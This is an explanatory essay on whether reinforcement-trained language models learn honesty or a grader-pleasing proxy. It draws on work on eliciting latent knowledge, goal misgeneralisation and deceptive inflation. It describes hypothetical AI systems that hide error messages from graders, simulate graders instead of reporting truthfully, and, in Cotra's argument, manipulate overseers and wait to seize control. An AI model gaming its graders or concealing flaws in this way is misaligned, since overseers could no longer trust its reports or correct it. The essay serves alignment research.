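# Do reinforcement-trained models learn the intended concept or the proxy they were rewarded for?

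## What can a model learn from the same reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions with a number called the reward and adjusting the system so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after first training them to predict very large amounts of text. Much of what developers want the model to learn during reinforcement learning, including honesty, is hard to write as a formula.

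The reward comes from a grader, either a person or a program, that can score only what it can detect. A developer who wants honest answers therefore ends up rewarding answers that look honest to the grader. On most training questions these are the same answers, so a model could learn either the intended concept (be honest) or a proxy that earned the same reward (look honest to the grader). The difference would affect the model's answers only out of distribution, on inputs of a kind that did not occur in training. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave one version of this problem its usual name, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when its developers cannot see the answer for themselves.

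### How a reward changes a policy

A model's policy is the rule it uses to choose an output for each input. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine this rule. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

Training runs in a loop. The model produces responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the shift as

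$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where θ stands for the weights, s for the prompt, a for the response, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives that response to that prompt. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response more likely. Ψ is a number for how good the response was. If Ψ is positive the response becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less. The changed policy then produces new responses and the loop starts again, often for thousands of rounds.

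Many algorithms compute Ψ by comparison. One that Lambert describes takes the reward for a response and subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose two of four responses earn 1 and the other two earn 0. For a response that earned 1, the other three average one third, so Ψ is two thirds. For a response that earned 0, Ψ is minus two thirds. If all four earn 1, every Ψ is zero and the weights do not change. So if two ways of answering always earn the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one over the other.

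The formula does not include the model's reason for giving the response. The gradient runs through whatever internal computation produced the response, so training strengthens that computation whether it tracked the truth or the grader's opinion. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which favours that starting point whatever it was, though many recent set-ups for training reasoning omit the penalty.

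### Where the reward comes from

For language models the reward usually has one of three sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. They generally assume that the probability of a person preferring response a₁ to response a₀ depends on the difference between their rewards:

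$$P(a_1 \succ a_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a_1) - R(a_0))}}$$

If a reward model gives two responses equal rewards, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If the rewards differ by 2, it predicts about an 88% chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring response. Once fitted, the model can score far more responses than people could read. But if the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a well-fitted reward model will tend to score the confident wrong answer higher.

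When a program can check the answer to a task, developers don't need human opinion. The program compares a solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs code against unit tests (short programs that check whether the code gives the right output in particular cases), and returns 1 or 0. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls this the standard paradigm for training after the first stage. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that it works only for tasks with a clear ground truth. Unit tests also cover only the cases their writer included.

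For open-ended work, developers increasingly use another language model as the grader. They give it a rubric, a list of checkable requirements, and it passes or fails the response on each. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of requirements passed, so a response that passes six out of eight earns 0.75. Here too, the grader may be wrong about whether a requirement has been met. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls all of these reward sources "proxy rewards". Some are much better proxies than others. For example, checking a response against a known numerical answer leaves far less room for opinion than comparing two essays.

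### Truthfulness, honesty and apparent honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a grader might be trying to reward and that everyday speech conflates. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the model believes. More precisely, an honest answer is one to which the model assigns at least as much probability as any other, given what it has observed. Philosophers disagree about whether and in what sense a language model has beliefs, but this definition requires only that the model have an internal picture of the world that assigns probabilities. Both truthfulness and honesty differ from apparent honesty, which is saying what the grader would judge to be honest or true.

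An example adapted from Friedl and colleagues shows how truthfulness, honesty and apparent honesty can differ. A model answers questions about the weather using instrument reports from a weather station. It learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind", but the grader, which uses the same report, doesn't know this. The temperature and rainfall readings lead the model to think a strong wind is most likely, when there is actually a light breeze. The truthful answer is "a light breeze", the honest answer is "a strong wind", and the apparently honest answer is "no wind", because that matches the report the grader will check.

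A model can always be honest by giving its best guess, but it may lack the information to be truthful. Developers cannot currently read a model's beliefs from its weights with any confidence, so they cannot reward honesty directly. They can reward true answers to questions where they know the truth, and hope that this also encourages honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a model that is capable enough and has the information it needs to answer correctly is honest exactly when it is truthful. Under those conditions, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty on the questions the grader can check.

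### Wrong reward, wrong goal, or too little ability

A model that does badly after training may have gone wrong in quite different ways, and the remedies differ too.

The reward itself may have been wrong, so that the model accurately learned something the grader approved of but the developers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) calls this specification gaming. It overlaps with what others call reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

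A model can learn the wrong goal even when every reward is correct, because more than one goal can fit the same rewards. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, a game-playing agent always found a coin in the same place during training, and when experimenters moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. Shah and colleagues use the term only when the model is able to do the intended task in the new situation and its behaviour there fits some other goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the model contains a representation of the goal or a desire to reach it.

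Or the model may lack the ability. When Shah and colleagues turned a navigating agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did not competently pursue any goal. They consider this kind of failure usually milder, because an agent that flounders does less damage than one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

Observers often cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone whether the reward was wrong or the model learned the wrong goal. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation: if training contained few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the rewards as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness,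 and they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case, the reward was wrong and the model learned it correctly. One InstructGPT researcher guessed that the raters had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues left the case open. I would check which answers the raters actually preferred on such questions, because further conversation with the model could not settle it.

### The code reviewer

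Another example from Friedl and colleagues shows how goal misgeneralisation could make a model dishonest. Developers want a model that reads a piece of code and answers "correct" or "buggy". An engineer supplies verdicts on the training examples, and the model earns a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the engineer's. Suppose, generously, that the developers use only code the engineer can judge, so every verdict in training is right. After training, someone gives the model a harder piece of code, such as a payment routine that works unless two requests arrive at the same instant, in which case it loses one. The engineer would read this routine and judge it correct.

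At least two policies fit the training examples. The honest policy reports what the model itself takes to be true of the code. The grader-simulating policy predicts what the engineer would say and says that. Their answers compare as follows, on the assumption that the model is able to recognise the bugs in question:

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest policy | Grader-simulating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
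| In training: sound code | correct | correct | correct |
| In training: a bug the engineer can find | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| After training: a bug the engineer would miss | correct | buggy | correct |
| After training: sound code that looks wrong to the engineer | buggy | correct | buggy |

A model with the grader-simulating policy may have all the information needed for an honest answer about the lost payment, but the policy does not report it. If the model could not recognise the bug, the honest policy would also answer "correct", and the failure would be due to a lack of ability.

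The code, answers and rewards in the training record are identical for both policies on every example, so the record cannot be used to tell the policies apart. Both earn the maximum reward each time. A million more examples of the same sort would not help, and neither would a more careful engineer, because the engineer already judged this code correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour does not determine which policy the model learns. Something other than the reward must therefore determine it, and Shah and colleagues name two candidates: chance, such as the random initial weights, and inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on one policy among several that fit the data equally well.

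The problem is worse without the generous assumption that the engineer caught every bug. If the engineer missed some during training and passed the code, the honest policy loses reward on those examples and the grader-simulating policy does not, so the training record now favours the wrong policy.

Developers could plant subtle bugs themselves, so that they know the right answer even where the engineer does not, and reward the model for giving it. This is worth doing, because it penalises a policy that predicts the unaided engineer. But a policy that predicts the verdicts of an engineer who has the list of planted bugs still fits all the rewards, and it differs from the honest policy on bugs that nobody planted and nobody can find. Better instruments can make hidden facts observable, as the telescope did with Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred before anyone saw it. However,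 Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

How much this matters depends on what people want the reviewer for. The two policies give the same answers on code that the engineer can judge, so the choice between them makes no practical difference to a user there. They differ only on code that the engineer cannot judge, where an independent reviewer would be most useful. An engineer who checks a wrong verdict of "correct" will agree with it, so the error will go unnoticed. Giving people the same data as the model is not always enough to prevent this. For example, a drone may stream its laser measurements to both its operator and the model that flies it, but the operator may be unable to interpret them.

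Shah and colleagues imagine a coding model whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. They think their full story, which ends in theft and bribery, is quite implausible as written, but its early part doesn't depend on those events. As long as people can tell good code from bad, the best way to get the click is to write good code, so one would expect a long record of useful work from both this model and the one its developers intended.

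## Can feedback on behaviour rule out the proxy?

If a model that pursues the proxy performs as well as the intended one wherever people can check, developers can try to check more by finding more careful graders, labelling harder examples, or comparing the model's answers with one another. Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge have studied how far these remedies can go, and much of their work uses a thought experiment about a vault.

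### The diamond and the hacked camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault with machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. The system includes a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while a hacked camera still shows a diamond on its pedestal. People who see only the video cannot tell which has happened.

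The predictor must somehow represent the hack to predict the footage from a hacked camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple scenes that people can understand, and hope it still answers correctly in scenes they cannot.

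At least two reporters would do well on the simple scenes. The direct translator translates the predictor's own representation of events into human terms. For instance, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, and the translator would find the point where the diamond is and describe it as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe. In the vault example, the direct translator corresponds to the honest policy and the human simulator to the grader-simulating policy. When a thief has hacked the camera well enough, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. A system that chose its actions by the simulator's answers would again have an incentive to tamper with the camera.

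Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that failure is possible, but not how common it would be.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a reporter answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions in training and earns 1 each time it agrees with the grader. Suppose also that the model has enough information to answer every question correctly, so the honest policy always gives the true answer. The two policies then earn the following:

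| Grader's errors in training | Honest policy | Grader-simulating policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20, all predictable | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20, all random | 980 | 980 |
| none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The grader's errors are predictable if, for example, all 20 occur in scenes with a fake diamond and the grader mistakes every fake for a real one. A policy that predicts the grader's judgments then earns 20 more points than the honest policy, because both earn the same reward on the other 980 questions.

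If the grader's errors are accidental, such as pressing the wrong key, nothing in a scene helps predict them. The best prediction of the grader's answer is then always the true answer, so a policy that simulates the grader gives the true answer to every question and earns no more reward than a policy that aims to answer truthfully.

Real errors are often partly predictable. If training contained 25 fake diamonds and the grader fell for 20 of them, a policy that always called fakes real would match the grader on 20 of the 25, while a truthful policy would match on only 5. The simulating policy would earn a total reward of 995, against 980 for the truthful one. But if the same 20 errors were spread over 50 equally convincing fakes, the grader would be right about 30 of them, and the truthful policy would earn more. Simulating the grader earns more reward than telling the truth only where the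 grader is more likely to be wrong than right, given the information available to the model.

Now suppose that a more capable system runs the vault and that the grader would be wrong on 300 of the next 1,000 questions. The simulating policy gives 300 false answers and the honest policy gives none. If the developers tested both with the same grader, the simulating policy would score 1,000 and the honest one 700.

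To address the 20 errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, and training an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. Developers could also search for the few training examples that push the reporter hardest towards simulation and relabel them more carefully. If the grader declined to judge the 20 doubtful scenes, simulation would lose its advantage, but the two policies would only tie again, each earning 980 out of 980.

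If the training method itself favours honesty, it may be enough for the honest policy to earn the same reward as the proxy, and this bias could also outweigh a small number of errors. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the honest policy, training could only tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The 2% error rate in the example is more than 200 times that limit.

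### Feedback that might break the tie

One way to favour honesty is to get labels from someone who knows more than the grader. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool an onlooker, and then report what really happened. Like planting bugs for the code reviewer, this penalises a policy that simulates the onlooker. Christiano and colleagues reply that a better simulator would avoid the penalty. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that the onlooker doesn't think to check. A policy that predicts what a person would conclude after checking all 100 would still match the operator's labels. It would go wrong only when an attack depends on something that no person understands, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's memory, and no operator could have supplied a training example of that.

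Developers might then use AI assistants to teach people more, so that operators can understand and label more unusual attacks. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would help, but they worry that training a predictor may produce knowledge with fewer resources than assistants need to turn it into explanations people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Where such a gap exists, a policy that simulates the best-informed person the developers have the resources to teach still fits all the labels.

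Feedback can also apply to several answers at once. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a prizewinning proposal submitted in response to Christiano and colleagues' report. The proposal starts from a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the untouched room on it. Raising the screen takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. Almost nothing changes in the room between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so honest answers should barely change either, but the simulating policy switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe".

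Developers could penalise such jumps if they could tell when two situations are nearly the same. They would have to judge this from the predictor's internal state, but similar internal states may not represent similar situations. For example, if the predictor stored its description of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" would greatly change the description while barely changing the state.

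More generally, people could look for inconsistent sets of answers. A policy could pass this check by working out which sets of answers people would find consistent, but that might take so much computation that answering honestly would be easier. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument against consistency checks far from conclusive. The Alignment Research Center found counterexamples to the main families of proposals, but some of them required extra pessimistic assumptions about the world. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues judged that training would probably need information beyond the reporter's behaviour. This was an informed opinion, and no one proved a related result until 2026.

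### Three theorems and their conditions

Friedl and colleagues model the world as a set of causally linked variables, only some of which the developers can observe. They represent a change of circumstances, such as weather reports starting to come from a hotter country, as a change in the probabilities of some variables. They call an agent robustly capable over a range of circumstances if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. This is an idealisation, because real training usually stops short of the maximum.

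Friedl and colleagues' theorem on honesty and truthfulness requires that the agent's observations determine the answer and that the agent is capable enough to use them. They illustrate a lack of capability with a football referee whose linesmen never err. He believes somebody has bribed them and overrules a correct call. He is honest but wrong, because his picture of the world is inaccurate.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent's internal model of the world approaches the true one as the agent approaches robust capability. If the observations determine the answer, that answer has probability 1 under the true model. Once its probability under the agent's own model exceeds one half, no other answer can be more probable, so the agent's best guess is correct. This holds for almost all environments in which the best answer varies with circumstances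 and the agent's answer affects nothing except the reward. The last condition is easier to meet in a quiz than with an assistant whose advice people act on.

Friedl and colleagues next consider a grader who makes learnable errors in training, meaning that the grader's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth, given the agent's information. The errors on fake diamonds are learnable when 20 of the 25 fooled the grader, but not when 20 of the 50 did. Friedl and colleagues prove that when errors are learnable, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because giving the grader's answer is the only way to earn the maximum reward. The proof needs no assumption about inductive bias.

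However, an agent that scores only 980 out of 1,000 is not robustly capable, so the theorem does not apply to it. The proof also determines the agent's answers only in circumstances that occurred in training. A policy that was dishonest only about fake diamonds would also score 1,000. Learnable errors therefore guarantee some dishonesty in a perfectly trained agent, but how far that dishonesty extends to new questions depends on how the agent generalises.

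Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers the code reviewer case, where the grader never errs in training but would err in some other circumstances. They conclude that a training method that does not favour some robustly capable agents over others may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent.

Much of this conclusion follows from the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. They have to prove that the simulator does perfectly in training, but it then follows directly that a method that may output any such agent may output the simulator. The theorem gives no probability, so it holds whether a method produces the simulator once in a million runs or every time. Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour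 is certain to produce an honest agent, but their proof supports this only for indifferent strategies.

Real training methods have inductive biases, so they are unlikely to be indifferent in fact. But the definition depends on what the developers know, so the theorem applies unless they have good evidence that their method reliably settles on honest policies. With that evidence, it would not apply even if they used the same feedback as everyone else. Developers therefore cannot infer that a model is honest from correct feedback alone. They also need an argument about the training method, and whether any such argument favours honesty is a separate question.

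The theorem also doesn't cover methods that draw on more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues hope researchers will try using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a source of feedback.

Several of Friedl and colleagues' other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. They assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. They also assume that the grader reasons from a correct picture of cause and effect. *ARC's first technical report*, in which the Alignment Research Center announced the vault problem, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Friedl and colleagues set that difficulty aside and still find that honesty and simulation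 score equally well. But their definitions don't specify what an honest answer would be if nothing in the model corresponded to "diamond".

Statisticians have long known how to reward honesty, but their method is hard to apply to models. An employer can pay a weather forecaster by a proper scoring rule, a formula that maximises her expected pay when she states her true probabilities. To use it, the employer has to find out what the weather was, and developers have no equivalent way to check answers to the questions that concern them. The formula also works only while the employer keeps paying. A model in use typically gets no reward for an honest answer, so it will be honest only if training has already made it so.

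### Graders who see only part of what happened

Graders can make predictable errors just because they did not see everything. For instance, ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing all the web pages the model consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards in such cases. It assumes that the grader forms a belief about what happened from the part they saw, and prefers whichever run of the system has the higher expected value under that belief.

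Their main example is an agent that installs software and can choose whether to hide error messages from a grader who sees only a log. The numbers here are made up to illustrate their set-up. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 10. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −8 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0.

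When the installation succeeds, the log reports it whether or not the agent was hiding errors. When the log is empty, the grader thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the job. The grader therefore values an empty log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2, which is better than a visible error. On average, the agent's options compare as follows:

| Agent's policy | True value | Value to the grader |
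|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −2 |

Training on this grader's preferences favours hiding errors, although showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when the learned policy looks better to the grader than a reference policy does, and the grader overestimates its results by more on average. The reference policy here is the truly best one, which shows errors. In the example, the grader overestimates each hidden failure by 6 and half the installations fail, so the average overestimate is 3, compared with none for the reference policy. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

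The opposite failure is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to stop the grader from underestimating its work. Lang and colleagues give the example of an installation that prints nothing when it succeeds. If the grader tends to assume from the silence that the agent skipped the installation, the agent does better in training by printing a long log, even though the grader would rather not read it.

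For any run, let G be its true value and G_obs its value to the grader. Let E⁺ be the amount by which the grader overestimates the run and E⁻ the amount by which the grader underestimates it, each set to zero when it does not apply. Then

$$G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

In the example, hiding errors gives 4 = 1 + 3 − 0 on average. Now suppose no policy both looks best to the grader and is truly best. The best-looking policy then has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best one. By the equation, it must also have a higher average E⁺ (deceptive inflation), a lower average E⁻ (overjustification), or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for settings where the same events always produce the same observations. The proof covers only policies that are optimal for the grader, so imperfectly trained ones may fail in other ways.

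A more suspicious grader would help in the installation example, because the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the grader thinks an empty log is more than 62.5% likely to conceal a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simple simulation of their own version of the example, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at the predicted level of suspicion. But the same suspicion can cause overjustification when an empty log really does mean success, so the right amount depends on what the agent tends to do. A grader who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would make no error on average, even without seeing anything, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

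### Modelling what the grader believes

Developers could instead leave the grader's beliefs unchanged and account for them when interpreting the feedback. In an early experiment, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) points out that developers who knew about the mistake could treat the feedback as approval of grasping, which is what the people believed they saw.

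This requires a model of what graders believe, and Lang and Forré consider an exact model unrealistic. They propose describing beliefs by features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", since people do not assign probabilities to every possible course of events. They also show that an inexact model can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one could. They suggest building such a model from existing large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

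Lang and colleagues show that even knowing the grader's beliefs exactly may not be enough. In the installation example, a grader who sees a success might think it equally likely that the agent had been hiding errors or showing them, and value what they see at 10. The developers can then infer that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average, but not what each is worth. Both could be worth 10, or a success with errors shown could be worth 0 and a success with errors hidden 20. If the developers used the values 0 and 20, hiding errors would appear to be worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−8) = 6 on average, and showing them −2.5. An agent trained on those values would hide errors, and no further comparisons by this grader would correct it, because the grader can't see which kind of success occurred.

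In other settings the feedback determines the values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Small mistakes in the model of the grader's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. The example with the long log is one of these settings. Ordinary training led to overjustification there, even though the feedback contained enough information to avoid it.

Lang and colleagues tried the method in four simulations in which they knew the simulated grader's beliefs exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the grader's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. In the fourth, a version of the installation example, the feedback left the values ambiguous and the agent learned to hide errors. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success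 to luck.

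## Which is the easier thing to learn?

When an honest policy and a grader-simulating one earn the same reward, the inductive bias of the training method determines which one the model learns. Researchers disagree about which policy that bias favors, partly because "easy to learn" can mean several things. A policy may be easy because it needs few new mechanisms in the network, because it reuses something the network can already do, or because it starts earning reward while the model is still bad at the alternatives. A policy can be easy in one of these ways and hard in another.

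### Why honesty might come naturally

Christiano sets out the hopeful argument, which he doubts, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Suppose developers train a model to make money and to answer questions about the world, and the training questions are all ones that people can answer reliably. The model buys shares in a company because it predicts a merger. It predicts the merger because it has inferred that the executives have been in talks for a month. The developers want it to report both the merger and the talks. The model already represents both, since it used them to choose the shares, so it only has to learn to put what it represents into words, and the same method would work for every question. To predict what people would answer, the model would also have to work out what they know about the company and where they would go wrong.

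After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected somebody to find a way to get capable models to generalise like this. He gives two reasons for doubt. First, if the training answers contain predictable errors, a policy that simulates the grader gets more reward, as with the fake diamonds. Second, if the model's main task already requires it to predict people, as making money usually does, it can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas it may have to learn from scratch to translate its own thoughts into language.

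Which policy is easier to learn depends heavily on what the network can already do. Suppose, using invented figures, that honesty requires a translator that takes 50 units of new machinery, and simulation requires a working model of people that takes 500. For a network that starts with neither, simulation takes ten times as much new machinery as honesty. If other training has already built the model of people, connecting it to the answers might take only 10 units, a fifth of what honesty requires. If earlier training has built the translator too, both policies need only a connection, and neither has an obvious advantage.

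Large language models probably come closest to having both, because of pretraining, their first stage of training on human text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. On this view, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer. Part of the evidence is that researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that are strong when a model processes text about people who flatter or keep secrets. When researchers add the same patterns to the model's activity in a conversation, the Assistant starts to flatter or keep secrets. If honesty works similarly, reinforcement learning doesn't have to build the concept from rewards alone.

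But models learn to portray flatterers as well as honest experts in pretraining. Suppose a model treated each rewarded answer strictly as evidence about the Assistant's character, starting with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an honest expert over a flatterer. Answers that both characters would give leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Suppose the grader then rewards the model for calling a fake diamond real, and a flatterer is nine times as likely to do that as an honest expert. One such example makes the odds even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 in favour of the flatterer. A character who is honest but easily fooled by fakes would also fit these examples, and a model that adopted that character would be wrong about fakes but truthful about other things. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and how far it will hold for future models.

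A concept from pretraining can also generalise far beyond the examples used in later training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, take this as a sign that the model had learned some general representation of obedience. They suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", which adds a restriction. But this doesn't favour honesty over apparent honesty, because "give answers that the raters will approve of" isn't restricted to English either and would probably generalise to French just as well.

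*What Values May an AI Learn?* disputes that honesty is simpler to learn than apparent honesty. In its hypothetical chatbot, a separate component called the critic learns to predict reward from the model's internal activity. To favour honest text, the critic has to compare the text with what the model takes to be true. To favour apparently honest text, it has to compare the text with what the model expects the user to believe. These comparisons are about equally complex, and a model that predicts users' replies has probably made both already. The critic is therefore likely to rely on the user's beliefs, which predict reward better whenever the user is mistaken. The essay cautions that actual language models don't work like this, because they start from human reasoning, whereas its critic starts from nothing. According to the essay, starting from human reasoning probably contributes a good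 deal to language models being mostly nice. It is unclear how long that will last as developers do more reinforcement learning.

Christiano and Richard Ngo once argued about how likely a model is to learn something like "just be helpful". Ngo thought that following instructions was more natural for a model to learn, because early in training it has little information about the people overseeing it and may not even have a concept of reward. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled their data, and so had, in effect, a simple model of the oversight process. He would still argue to people who thought a good generalisation very unlikely that the chance was at least 25% or 50% if developers really tried, and to optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%.

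Christiano's main comparison was with breeding animals. He thought it plausible, though hard, to breed an animal for helpfulness, but he expected the trait to become distorted eventually if people relied on it in circumstances increasingly unlike those it was bred in. He had more hope for a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful long enough to help train a slightly more capable one. However, developers could not easily find out which training methods work, because a model that had learned the wrong thing would also behave well for a long time.

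### Why the proxy might win

Ajeya Cotra argues in detail that the model would learn the proxy in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a single model on human feedback across a wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. To do well, the model has to understand a lot about the world, including how its developers train it and how its graders think. The graders make systematic mistakes, so in some situations the model gets more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. It therefore gets the most reward by always looking safe and helpful and by manipulating people when that increases its reward, which Cotra calls playing the training game. If the developers catch the model trying to seize control and penalise it, they may only teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

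Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to build them, and companies take only obvious precautions. Her argument about honesty requires only that graders make predictable errors and that the model can predict them. Reward does not have to be the model's final goal, because a model with another goal could also try to earn reward while people remain in control of it.

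Ngo and colleagues make a similar but more general argument. Other things being equal, they expect a policy to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. If graders regularly reward answers because of their own false beliefs, being convincing correlates with reward more consistently than telling the truth does. The recorded score correlates with reward even when graders make no errors, so in principle a model could come to pursue the score after training in which every reward was correct.

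A more capable model can copy a mistaken source more faithfully. In experiments, small language models often ignore false labels on the examples in a prompt, while larger ones follow the pattern and produce more falsehoods. However, the models in these experiments pick up the errors from the prompt, with no change to their weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning would do.

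A commenter on Cotra's essay objected that much of what people want never conflicts with reward. Graders don't reward a model for torturing kittens or for making the graders predictably unhappier. The commenter argued that avoiding such things is a simple and consistent aim, and that aims like this should become a large part of what the model learns early, before it can reason about its graders. By the time it can, it will already have reliable ways of doing what people want and will face little pressure to start valuing reward instead. The commenter thought reward would conflict with these aims only through rare accidents, such as an operator's error.

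Cotra replied that the pressure is continuous, because in almost every complex task a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and not being fully forthright, for instance by covering up small flaws in its work. The reader found this convincing but asked whether a model would deal with each weakness in its graders by learning a separate exception to its usual behaviour or by reasoning about reward each time. Even if the model did some reasoning about reward, reward might remain only one of its motives.

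A code reviewer that is honest except about its own mistakes would still report the lost payment in somebody else's routine, but one that had replaced honesty with reasoning about reward would not mention it whenever the engineer was likely to miss it.

Evidence is mixed on whether training replaces an old solution that works. Research the reader cited suggests that once a network is accurate enough, it may not switch to a better solution, even a simpler one. But in experiments on "grokking", networks switch to a general solution long after they have fitted their training data. This happens mostly when the training method penalises large weights.

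With more careful grading, developers might discover weeks later that a model had misled its grader, and correct the reward. Cotra pointed out that this would discourage the model from exploiting its grader, because somebody else might audit the work. But it would also favour models that care about their final reward, after every correction, including any corrections they could bring about by taking control of the records.

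### Why neither might be learned whole

Honesty and grader simulation are each a single policy that a model would apply to every question. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives reasons to expect something more piecemeal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing rubbish, bins and its arm movements, so training builds up routines such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". The robot may later find out that the button causes these changes, but nobody has rewarded it for acting on that knowledge, so Turner sees no reason why it would go for the button. If it has come to value tidy rooms, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again and tidy less.

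Turner answers the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people do not devote their lives to that. This comparison shows that a creature selected for something won't necessarily pursue it, but it doesn't show that a model is unlikely to pursue reward.

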